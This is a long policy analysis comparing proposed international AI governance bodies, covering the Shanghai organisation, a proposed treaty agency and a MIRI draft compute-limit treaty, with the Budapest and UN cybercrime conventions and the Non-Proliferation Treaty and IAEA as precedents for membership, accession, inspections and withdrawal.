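A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI bodies and texts. Their paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scores each one on how widely it admits members, from 0 for a small club to 1 for one open to any state. It also gives a point for each of five signs of formality: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

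To measure a body's priorities, they rated the emphasis it gives to each of several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a body stresses sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it stresses rights and safety. A separate score, from 0 to 2, measures how much attention the body gives to closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

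| Body or text | Breadth (0 to 1) | Orientation | Development (0 to 2) | Formality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai organisation, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| OECD AI principles | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | 0.40 | −1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that no established body combined membership open to any state, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development. The only other text to do so was a declaration China issued in 2023. None of the eight Western-led bodies and texts centred on development. This helps to explain why 29 governments signed so readily, and it is a fair criticism of the OECD and the Council of Europe.

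The orientation formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a body that fully emphasised all five would score +1, not 0. The Shanghai organisation's score of +2 does not show that China ignored safety. The organisation could have scored 1 on safety, 1 on each of the three added principles and 0 on rights. The plan that Li announced in 2025 also lists safety and controllability among its principles. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested whether other researchers would assign the same scores.

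The study's classification of the OECD principles is also doubtful. It lists them as open only to states with certain capabilities, but the OECD invites every non-member to endorse them. Correcting this would move the OECD closer to the UN on breadth, but not beside the Shanghai organisation, because the OECD would still emphasise rights and safety.

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about the organisation's membership. They expected most members to be developing countries, and they are. They expected no political condition for membership, and a list that includes Brazil, Georgia, Cuba and Iran suggests there is none in practice. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both. The first two predictions were easy to make in June 2026, after China had spent nearly a year looking for members. The overlap is more informative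 because it shows that some governments do not regard the two groups as opposing camps.

The low formality score is already out of date, since the organisation now has a charter and a list of founders, but the questions behind it remain important. Guey and colleagues note that sceptics had asked who would pay, who would decide and how an organisation open to everyone could make effective rules. They think the organisation will mostly serve as a place where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. The summit in Beijing fits that description better than it fits the description of a regulator.

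### What powers it could have

Jianyun Huang, a lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a much stronger organisation in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published a week after the signing. He argues that separate national rules let developers move to wherever the rules are weakest, burden companies with conflicting requirements and leave some risks uncovered. He therefore wants a treaty body to set safety standards, monitor compliance and help poorer countries obtain the technology.

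Huang borrows from several existing bodies. He takes binding commitments and inspections from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear watchdog. He would introduce them through a framework convention followed by protocols, because the agency's statute took years to conclude and its members often reach deadlock.

The most practical part of the plan comes from civil aviation. Under Article 38 of the International Civil Aviation Organization's founding convention, a country can depart from a standard but must notify the organisation of the difference, which makes it visible to other governments and airlines. An AI body could use the same rule for model testing before its members were ready to accept inspectors. A government could comply by truthfully reporting that it does not test its models at all, but other countries would then know and could refuse to let those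 models into their markets.

Huang also proposes a facility for evaluating frontier models and a shared pool of computing power, each under its own protocol with suitable voting rules. Richer members would pay for a fund to support technology transfer. Like the Council of Europe's convention, his organisation would leave military AI to other treaties.

Huang's plan goes well beyond the organisation's announced functions. Both include standards and help for poorer countries, but only Huang's plan includes inspections and binding safety tests. The plan also needs China to let an international facility examine its companies' models. If the Chinese government offered that, even for one model, it would give other states more reason to trust the organisation than new signatures would.

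### Whether either could become the convention

| | Council of Europe convention | Shanghai organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | The EU and the United States | China |
| Main content | Duties to protect rights, manage risks and report on progress | Cooperation on standards, access and open-source AI |
| How outsiders join | By invitation, with every party's consent | By signing, often through an ambassador, in the first weeks |
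| Depositary | The Council of Europe's Secretary General | The Chinese government |
| Leading frontier developers' home states | The United States signed but may not ratify | China |

The Council of Europe's convention has the better legal foundation for binding rules. Its parties have accepted a legal duty to assess risks and agreed to report on it. To turn it into a convention on frontier AI, they would have to add a protocol with thresholds and testing, extend it to development before release, and close the gap in its coverage of private companies. They would also have to change the invitation procedure or leave China out. Including China may be impossible, since members of an organisation devoted to European democracy could hardly set aside its values for the most powerful applicant.

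The Shanghai organisation already includes China, which any effective agreement on frontier models needs, and it has shown that it can attract African and Asian states. If its members agreed on binding safety rules, those rules would reach DeepSeek and Alibaba, which an OECD convention could not. But the rules would not cover American developers, and China could raise the same objection that an American president could make to an OECD treaty.

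Either treaty is therefore unlikely to grow into a convention covering both leading powers. More realistically, the two groups could use the same tests and the same definition of a serious incident. The Shanghai organisation already plans to harmonise standards, and the Council of Europe's parties must assess risks by some method. A government in one group could then accept test results from the other without joining it. Common tests would not oblige anyone to stop a release, but they would leave less to negotiate if the United States and China later wanted a treaty.

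### States asked to choose

So far, governments have mostly avoided choosing one initiative over another. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and the Shanghai agreement in 2026. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe and is a founding signatory of the Shanghai agreement. South Africa signed the Shanghai agreement in July and joined the Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier models in September.

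Kazakhstan has gone furthest in joining several initiatives. On 25 June 2026 its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed up in Washington to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, and to an American partnership on AI. Kazakhstan was the first country in its region to join Pax Silica, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). The partnership promotes regulation that favours innovation, support for start-ups and research, according to the government's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Madiyev signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks after the Washington signings, and in September Kazakhstan signed the Norwegian-Finnish call.

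This makes sense for a country that wants chips, investment and models from any willing supplier. None of these arrangements requires much, so their duties do not conflict. A country could probably join the Shanghai organisation and still meet every requirement of the Council of Europe's convention.

Binding rules on frontier models might change that. Suppose the Shanghai organisation offers a country benefits worth 3 and imposes no duties. A new safety convention offers benefits worth 5, such as market access and testing equipment, but complying with it costs 3, leaving a gain of 2. If the country can join both, it gains 5 and accepts the safety duties. If it must choose, it gains more from the Shanghai organisation (3 rather than 2), and the convention loses a party.

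The convention's founders could respond to a rival body by offering states more or demanding less of them. Weaker safety duties would cost the founders' treasuries nothing, so finance ministers might prefer them, and the rivalry would then reduce safety. Better offers would have the opposite effect, and could give poorer countries more computing power and training than a single body would have. Competition would be least harmful if the founders fixed the safety duties in the treaty and competed only on benefits.

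The founders could avoid forcing states to choose between AI bodies by letting parties belong to any other body, provided they met the testing duties. But a convention cannot stop an outside power from setting its own conditions. The United States might refuse to sell advanced chips to members of a Chinese-led organisation, or China might give those members earlier access to new models. A country such as Kazakhstan would then have to weigh its safety commitments against its supply of computing power, even if the convention did not require it to choose.

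## Cybercrime: a regional treaty opened to the world, then a rival at the United Nations

Governments have tried both a smaller organisation and the UN as host for a treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, has 82 parties from every region, but China, India and Russia have never joined. In December 2019 Russia won a vote in the General Assembly to start work on a separate treaty at the UN. That treaty is open to every state and 96 have signed it, but only three had ratified it by early December 2026, so it does not yet bind anyone.

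### How the Budapest Convention spread

The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalise hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. If a fraudster in Accra used an email account with an American company, Ghana's police can ask the United States to make the company preserve the records before it deletes them, and then request a copy. This cooperation covers any crime that leaves electronic evidence.

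The Council of Europe's members wrote the text with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States, and those four could sign it without an invitation. Under Article 37, any other non-member state needs an invitation and the consent of every party, as with the Council's later AI convention. The Council of Europe's *Accession by States which are not member States* (2022) sets out the usual steps. The applicant's foreign minister writes to the Secretary General, staff consult the Council's members and the parties that are not members, and the Committee of Ministers decides. A state then has five years to use its invitation.

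In practice the procedure has not been very restrictive. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* describes the treaty as open to "any country ready to implement it" and treats a draft law as evidence of readiness. In June 2026, 13 states had invitations to join, including Kazakhstan, Kenya and Malaysia. The table counts parties by the date they deposited their acceptance.

| Parties from | End of 2010 | End of 2020 | June 2026 |
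|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | 29 | 44 | 45 |
| Africa | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| The Americas | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Asia and the Pacific, including Israel | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 30 | 65 | 82 |

At the end of 2010 the United States was the only party to the Convention on Cybercrime from outside the Council of Europe. Since 2020, 16 of the 17 new parties have been non-members. Most are small or middle-sized countries. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) shows that seven of the latest 14 to join are African and five are in the Pacific.

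Training helped the treaty spread. The Council of Europe runs an office with 47 staff that helps countries reform their cybercrime laws and may give priority to states that ask to join. The Council says that by December 2025, 134 states had criminal laws in line with the treaty, up from 70 in 2013. Some would probably have passed such laws anyway as more of their people went online. Still, more than 50 states had adopted the treaty's standards without joining it.

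Copying the treaty's rules into national law does not oblige other states to help, so a state that wants evidence from abroad has a reason to join. The Council of Europe says that companies are more likely to cooperate with police from states that have joined, and that parties can help negotiate later agreements. One of these, a protocol opened for signature in May 2022, would let police ask companies abroad directly for a subscriber's details. Even states that have worked together for years can be slow to accept more demanding duties. By June 2026, for example, 48 states had signed the protocol without ratifying it and four had ratified, one short of the five it needs to enter into force.

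### Why Russia, India and Brazil objected

Russia objected mainly to Article 32(b), which lets police in one party obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees. For example, a businesswoman in Paris could give French police access to her files on a server in Moscow, and they could copy the files without telling the Russian authorities. Russia regarded this as a breach of its sovereignty. As a member of the Council of Europe until 2022, it could have joined the treaty without an invitation, so it had not been shut out.

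India and Brazil objected to joining a treaty that they had not helped to negotiate. They could ask for an invitation, but they would have to accept the text as it stood. After joining, they could amend it only if every other party agreed.

Brazil later changed its mind and acceded in November 2022, after the Council invited it in December 2019. The original text was still the one Brazil had long refused, but Brazilian investigators increasingly needed data held by American companies. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) notes that Nigeria also joined during the UN negotiations. Practical benefits can therefore overcome the objection to a text written by others.

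India has not joined the Budapest Convention. Its security agencies also worried about sharing data with foreign police, so taking part in the original talks might not have persuaded it to join. South Africa is a clearer reason not to put too much weight on helping to write a treaty. It helped to write the convention and signed it in 2001, but has never ratified it.

### From a Russian proposal to a UN treaty

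Russia circulated its own draft convention at the UN in 2017. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to write a treaty (resolution 74/247). China and India voted in favour, while the United States and the EU's members voted against. According to Lawfare, Western governments had urged other countries to join the Budapest Convention instead.

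The opponents took part in the talks even though they had lost the vote. EU Cyber Direct describes Australia, which had voted against the resolution, as active in the committee that followed. An Australian vice-chair, Briony Daley Whitworth, helped to lead the work on police powers and international cooperation, two of the most sensitive subjects. Brazil and Nigeria, which had by then joined the Budapest Convention, also provided vice-chairs.

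The committee held eight rounds of talks between February 2022 and August 2024, starting days after Russia invaded Ukraine. It had to seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds vote if that failed. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records that 155 member states attended the last round.

The final text was closer to the Budapest Convention than to what Russia had first proposed. A Council of Europe presentation described the UN treaty's core concepts as copied from the Budapest Convention and called the treaty the "maximum achievable and agreeable result". Russia got its way on cross-border access, since the UN treaty has no equivalent of Budapest's Article 32(b). Under Article 5 of the UN treaty, nothing in it entitles a party to exercise powers on another state's territory that the other state reserves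 to itself.

The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024. Its earlier opponents accepted it largely because they had helped decide what went into it.

### The human rights objections and the safeguards

Human rights groups objected that the treaty would help governments spy on their critics. Two provisions of the final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), explain the concern. Article 23 requires each party to empower its police to collect electronic evidence of any crime. Article 40 requires parties to help one another collect such evidence of "serious crimes", those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Because national law sets the sentence, a government that punishes insults to the president with five years in prison could ask other parties for a blogger's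 messages.

Security researchers had a different worry, which independent evaluators of AI systems would share. Article 7 makes it a crime to enter a computer system "without right". A state may limit the offence to people with a dishonest purpose, but where it does not, a researcher who probes a company's system without permission and reports a flaw might face prosecution.

The negotiators included several safeguards. Article 24 requires national safeguards that protect human rights and keep the use of police powers proportionate. Article 6(2) rules out reading the treaty as permission to suppress rights such as free expression. Article 40 lets a government refuse to help another state if the act under investigation is not a crime in its own country, or if helping would harm its sovereignty or security. Under Article 40(22), it also has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds to believe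 that the request aims to punish someone for reasons such as their race, religion or political opinions.

At the last session, Iran asked for votes on deleting three of these provisions. It lost each time.

| Provision | To delete | To keep | Abstained | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), no suppression of rights | 23 | 102 | 26 | Delete | Abstained | Delete |
| Article 24, limits on police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 | Delete | No vote recorded | Keep |
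| Article 40(22), refusing to assist persecution | 25 | 109 | 17 | Delete | Delete | Delete |

The committee settled the argument by voting, then approved the whole text without a vote. If it had needed consensus, Iran could have held up the treaty until the others gave way. Iran, Russia and China all signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, and India signed in September 2026. Governments can evidently lose a vote on a text and still sign it, at least when the duties they dislike are easy to accept.

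The safeguards work best when the government that receives a request wants to refuse. Germany could decline to hand over a dissident's messages, but Article 40(22) would not stop a government friendlier to the requesting state from sending them. Article 24 mostly leaves the details of these safeguards to national law. A state that thought another was abusing the treaty could take the dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but a party may opt out of this procedure, and all three states that have ratified so far have opted out.

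The Budapest Convention also relies on national law for its safeguards, in similar wording. Parties check an applicant's laws before inviting it, but the check seems to be mainly about whether the applicant can investigate cybercrime and cooperate, and it does not apply to Council of Europe members. Azerbaijan, a member whose courts have jailed journalists and government critics, has been a party since 2010.

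### Many signatures, three ratifications

The UN treaty received 72 signatures at its signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists more from 2026, including those of Germany, Canada, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December.

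The treaty enters into force 90 days after the fortieth state accepts it. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have done so, so 37 more are needed. Observers had expected faster progress. After the signing in Hanoi, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime thought that reaching 40 should not take long. VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* quoted the political scientist Carl Thayer, who thought it could happen before the end of 2026.

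The number of ratifications required is a large part of the difference between the two treaties. The UN treaty needs 40 to enter into force. The Budapest Convention needed only five, including three from Council of Europe members, and still took more than two and a half years. With a threshold of 40, it would not have entered into force until 2013. The UN treaty may move faster because many of its signatories already have suitable laws, but a small group that is ready to cooperate cannot begin under it until 40 states have ratified.

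The main powers have taken different positions:

- China signed in Hanoi but has not ratified, and it is already seeking additional crimes in a protocol.
- The EU also signed in Hanoi, and the European Commission proposed in July 2025 that it accept the treaty. Two-thirds of its member states have signed. The EU's own acceptance would not count towards the 40 in addition to theirs.
- The United States has not signed. The State Department told The Record after the ceremony that it "continues to review the treaty".

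It would matter a great deal if the United States stayed out of the UN convention, because American companies hold much of the data that foreign police want. The United States is already a party to the Budapest Convention, so a government that needs this data may find it more useful to join that treaty than to ratify the UN one.

### The two texts compared

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
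|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Council of Europe members and four other states | A committee open to all UN members |
| Main crimes | Hacking, data and system interference, computer fraud, child abuse material, copyright offences | Most of the same, plus grooming, sharing intimate images without consent and money laundering, but not copyright offences |
| Sharing evidence | For any crime with electronic evidence | For the treaty's own crimes and those with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
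| Police access to data abroad without asking the government there | Allowed if a person with authority over the data consents | No such right |
| Safeguards | National law, which must protect rights and respect proportionality | Much the same, plus Articles 6(2) and 40(22) |
| Accession | By invitation, with every party's consent | Open to any state |
| Status | 82 parties in June 2026 | Three ratifications of the 40 needed |

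The UN treaty covers more kinds of abuse than the Budapest Convention and has clearer language on human rights, but it requires parties to share evidence for fewer crimes. The Council of Europe's *The “Budapest” Convention on Cybercrime and the draft United Nations treaty* (2024) points out that it also lacks the newer tools in the Budapest Convention's 2022 protocol. The Council expects its own treaty to remain the more trusted one for the foreseeable future. It has an interest in that prediction, but the slow ratification of the UN treaty has so far supported it.

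Open accession also gives a treaty's existing parties little control over what newcomers accept. When Qatar ratified, it excluded the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law and its social values. The Dutch Treaty Database records no objections. If this reservation stands, one of the first three states to accept the treaty will not be bound by its articles on three of the main crimes. The founders of an AI convention could forbid reservations to its central duties, so that a state could not, for example, join but exclude model testing.

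### The next round, which includes AI

The states that wanted a broader treaty have another chance. When the General Assembly adopted the text, it told the committee to negotiate a protocol on additional crimes. The first session, due two years after adoption, will take place in January 2027.

Several proposals concern AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI. China would also let states hold advertising, payment and technical support companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism and offences involving historical content, and has a catch-all clause for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems.

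These proposals would control what people do and publish with AI, but would do little to make developers test dangerous models. A government could use a ban on false information against its critics, but the ban would not stop a developer from releasing a model capable of attacking a power grid. A UN treaty that mentions AI therefore does not necessarily address frontier risks. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds new crimes. Anjum and Abdalla agree, because the original treaty already applies to crimes committed with AI.

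Under Article 62, the treaty must have at least 60 parties before they can consider a protocol for adoption. They must then seek consensus, but can adopt the protocol by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach it. A cautious government can join the main treaty without accepting Russia's list, and it can vote on the protocol only if it joins.

Governments also disagree about how much non-governmental groups should be able to take part, which was the main reason they could not agree on rules for the conference of the parties at a meeting in January 2026. The parties to an AI convention would probably have the same argument about independent evaluators and safety researchers, whose evidence could embarrass a government or its companies.

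### Joining a text and shaping it

An AI convention that admitted any state able to carry out its duties would avoid one of the barriers in Article 37. But it would not answer India's complaint, because the founders would have chosen the definitions, the voting rules and which subjects to leave out before India could join. Excluded states that can win a vote in the General Assembly may write their own treaty, as happened with cybercrime.

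The founders could reduce this risk by inviting large non-members to help draft the treaty and by scheduling a review at which later parties could change the text by a qualified majority. Neither step would satisfy a government that objects to the substance. Russia could have joined the Budapest negotiations as a member of the Council of Europe, and still rejected Article 32(b). China might refuse foreign testing of its companies' models even if it had helped write the rest of the treaty.

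A rival treaty does less damage in cybercrime than it might in AI. Article 60 of the UN convention lets states keep using their existing agreements, so Britain and Brazil can still exchange evidence under the Budapest Convention and use the UN treaty with China. Investigators gain from having both, whereas AI treaties with different safety tests could undercut each other. A rival would also probably appear much sooner in AI. The General Assembly voted to write another cybercrime treaty eighteen years after the Budapest Convention was signed, but China and its partners founded their AI organisation before any convention on frontier models existed.

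Going first gave the Budapest Convention's supporters influence over the UN treaty. When the UN talks began, they had a tested text and 66 parties with experience of using it, and much of that text went into the new treaty. The founders of a small AI convention could hope for the same influence over a later UN text, provided they took part in the talks even if they had voted against holding them.

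## Nuclear weapons: two rivals write the text and most of the world joins

The United States and the Soviet Union together wrote the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, and almost every state has since joined it. On cybercrime, by contrast, Russia rejected the Budapest Convention and started a rival treaty at the UN. The NPT is therefore the closest precedent for an AI agreement that begins with the United States and China. But the NPT mostly restricted other countries, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would have to restrict the two that wrote it.

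### A text from Washington and Moscow

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons took place at the UN and failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would run all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

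The negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which first met in 1962. It had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight from neither side. The General Assembly endorsed the committee and received its reports, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on its members and chaired it jointly. France refused to take its seat, and China was not a member.

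The main obstacle was an American plan to give NATO allies, including West Germany, a share in a joint nuclear force. After the United States dropped the plan, the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts in August 1967. Non-nuclear states then won several changes. The 1967 drafts had no article on disarmament and no end date, but the final text requires negotiations on disarmament and sets an initial term of 25 years.

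In June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including France, India and Brazil. The UN gave other governments a chance to amend and endorse the text, but the United States and the Soviet Union controlled the drafting. They and Britain kept the treaty's records.

Article IX required ratification by the three depositaries and 40 other states before the treaty could enter into force. Any of the three depositaries could therefore have blocked it, whereas no single exporter could block the anti-bribery convention. Giving them this power was reasonable, since the treaty would have achieved little without all three. It entered into force in March 1970 with slightly more than 40 parties. An AI treaty could copy this formula and require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of others.

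### An unequal bargain that most states accepted

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Under Articles I and II, these states may not help others to obtain nuclear weapons, and every other party promises never to acquire them. Article III requires the non-nuclear parties, but not the five nuclear powers, to accept international inspections of their nuclear material.

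In return, Article IV recognises the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear technology and directs parties that can help others with it to do so. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Neither promise has a deadline. Many non-nuclear governments think the nuclear powers have broken the second promise, and 95 states have signed the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

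Most countries joined the NPT despite its unequal duties. Any state can join at any time, without an invitation. China and France did so in 1992, 22 years after the treaty entered into force. They joined as nuclear powers because they had tested weapons before the cut-off date. Brazil, which had considered the treaty discriminatory, followed in 1998. The treaty now has 190 or 191 parties, depending on whether North Korea is counted.

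India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the treaty. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the treaty's cut-off date, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state, after giving up its weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991. An AI treaty that gave special rights to countries that had frontier developers on a fixed date would create a similar problem for any country that caught up later.

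The nuclear powers can also block changes to the treaty. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. The parties have never amended the treaty. They hold a review conference every five years, but the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

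### An agency beside the UN

The NPT has no organisation of its own and relies for inspections on the IAEA, which was founded 11 years before the treaty. The agency is linked to the UN but not part of it, which makes it a third option for hosting an AI body.

Delegates adopted the agency's statute in 1956, at a conference at UN headquarters. The statute is a separate treaty. The agency has about 180 members, its own budget and staff, and an annual conference of all members. A board of 35 governments makes most decisions, and no member has a veto. Some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the conference elects the rest by region.

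A 1957 agreement links the International Atomic Energy Agency to the UN. The agency reports to the General Assembly every year, but the Assembly cannot set its budget or choose its head. The agency is not a UN specialised agency like the WHO, and it can report directly to the Security Council. If a country breaks its inspection agreement, the agency's board is supposed to inform the Council. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, which later imposed sanctions.

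Because the treaty and the agency are separate, they can have different members. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA, and its inspectors visit some of their facilities, even though none of the three has joined the NPT. Taiwan, which could not join a convention deposited with the UN Secretary-General, accepts inspections under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. An AI agency could likewise test models in countries that had not accepted every limit in the treaty. Norway has compared the institution it proposed in September to the IAEA.

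This arrangement's weakness is enforcement, which depends on the veto powers in the Security Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. If an AI agency reported that an American or Chinese laboratory had broken the rules, that laboratory's government could block any response by the Council.

### A draft that begins with the United States and China

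Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what an AI treaty led by the two powers might contain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their draft would therefore stop development towards it, possibly for decades, instead of letting companies continue once their models passed safety tests.

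The draft forbids training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need prior approval. Owners could keep using older models but could not retrain them extensively. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban.

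Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall to a third each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. At the estimated rate, a developer could match it a year later with 10²⁴, the most the draft allows. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, although such research would be harder to police than chips. MIRI's researchers think this restriction is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

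The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. The council would fund a technical body, set its budget and appoint its head. Either member could veto the body's decisions. Any training between the two limits would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A Brazilian university could therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing to train a model smaller than those American and Chinese companies were already running.

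The council could admit more members or invite other parties to its discussions, but it could amend the treaty by itself. The other parties could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. A state joining this treaty would therefore have to accept future changes in advance, which the Vienna Convention's default rule does not require. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members, none with a veto.

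The consensus rule also weakens inspections. If a party suspected a secret project, inspectors could make a surprise visit only with the whole council's agreement, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these visits, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. To compensate, the MIRI draft lets both powers use their intelligence agencies and gives them all the information the technical body collects.

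### Joining the draft agreement, or staying outside

MIRI's draft treaty aims for global participation, but none of its 15 articles deals with accession or entry into force. Under the default rules of treaty law, a single state could then delay the treaty's entry into force or block another state from joining. The NPT's open accession clause would serve MIRI's aim much better.

Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other state. Parties would gain protection and access to AI hardware, and sanctions could pressure governments that refused. Wide membership is important to the plan because they estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before another country did.

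Under the draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties. The draft would also authorise "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. Governments would have to try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. The other parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

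That promise would not bind the target. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the article refers to cases where an armed attack occurs, and many governments reject strikes against dangers that are still years away. The Charter also takes priority over other treaties, so two powers and their partners could not make such a strike lawful by agreeing to it among themselves. The Security Council could authorise force, so MIRI's plan may depend on the UN more than it appears to, despite having a separate council.

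| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the leading powers | They keep their weapons but may not spread them | The same training limits as everyone else |
| Who can change the text | A majority of parties, including all five nuclear powers and the parties on the IAEA's board | The executive council alone |
| Inspections | The IAEA, mainly in non-nuclear states | A technical body in all parties, with American and Chinese inspectors |
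| Treatment of non-parties | Nuclear exports to them require inspections | A presumption against selling them chips, and possible use of force |
| How a state joins | Open accession | No accession article |

The draft treats the leading powers' companies more strictly than the NPT treats the nuclear powers, but gives other states less say in changing the rules. Hatz notes the criticism that plans built on a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint critics also make about nuclear rules. Washington and Moscow reduced this problem by letting other states revise their text before the General Assembly voted on it, and Washington and Beijing could do the same.

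Feasibility is a greater obstacle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and that signing it would mean ending the American lead, forgoing useful technology and risking the exposure of secrets. Their case for accepting these drawbacks depends on the danger being as great as they believe. A government that thought superintelligence was distant or controllable would see little reason to accept them.

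### Getting out

A state can withdraw from the NPT if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Article X requires three months' notice, though Finke gives the period as six. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, just before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal. In 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and Security Council sanctions have not made it disarm.

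To prevent a state from using the treaty in this way, the MIRI draft would require a party to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Others could still use force against it afterwards. These terms might restrain a small country, but the United States or China would hardly dismantle its own industry in order to leave. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips.

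Finke considers a different kind of exit, in which the parties relax the limits because AI has become safer. None of the earlier treaties in the paper's survey, including the NPT, specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement. Writing on the assumption that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit training compute, Finke recommends these terms:

- The agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits.
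- Its conditions must cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.
- If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A party can leave early, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, the parties would have time to leave and respond before that country finished building one. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

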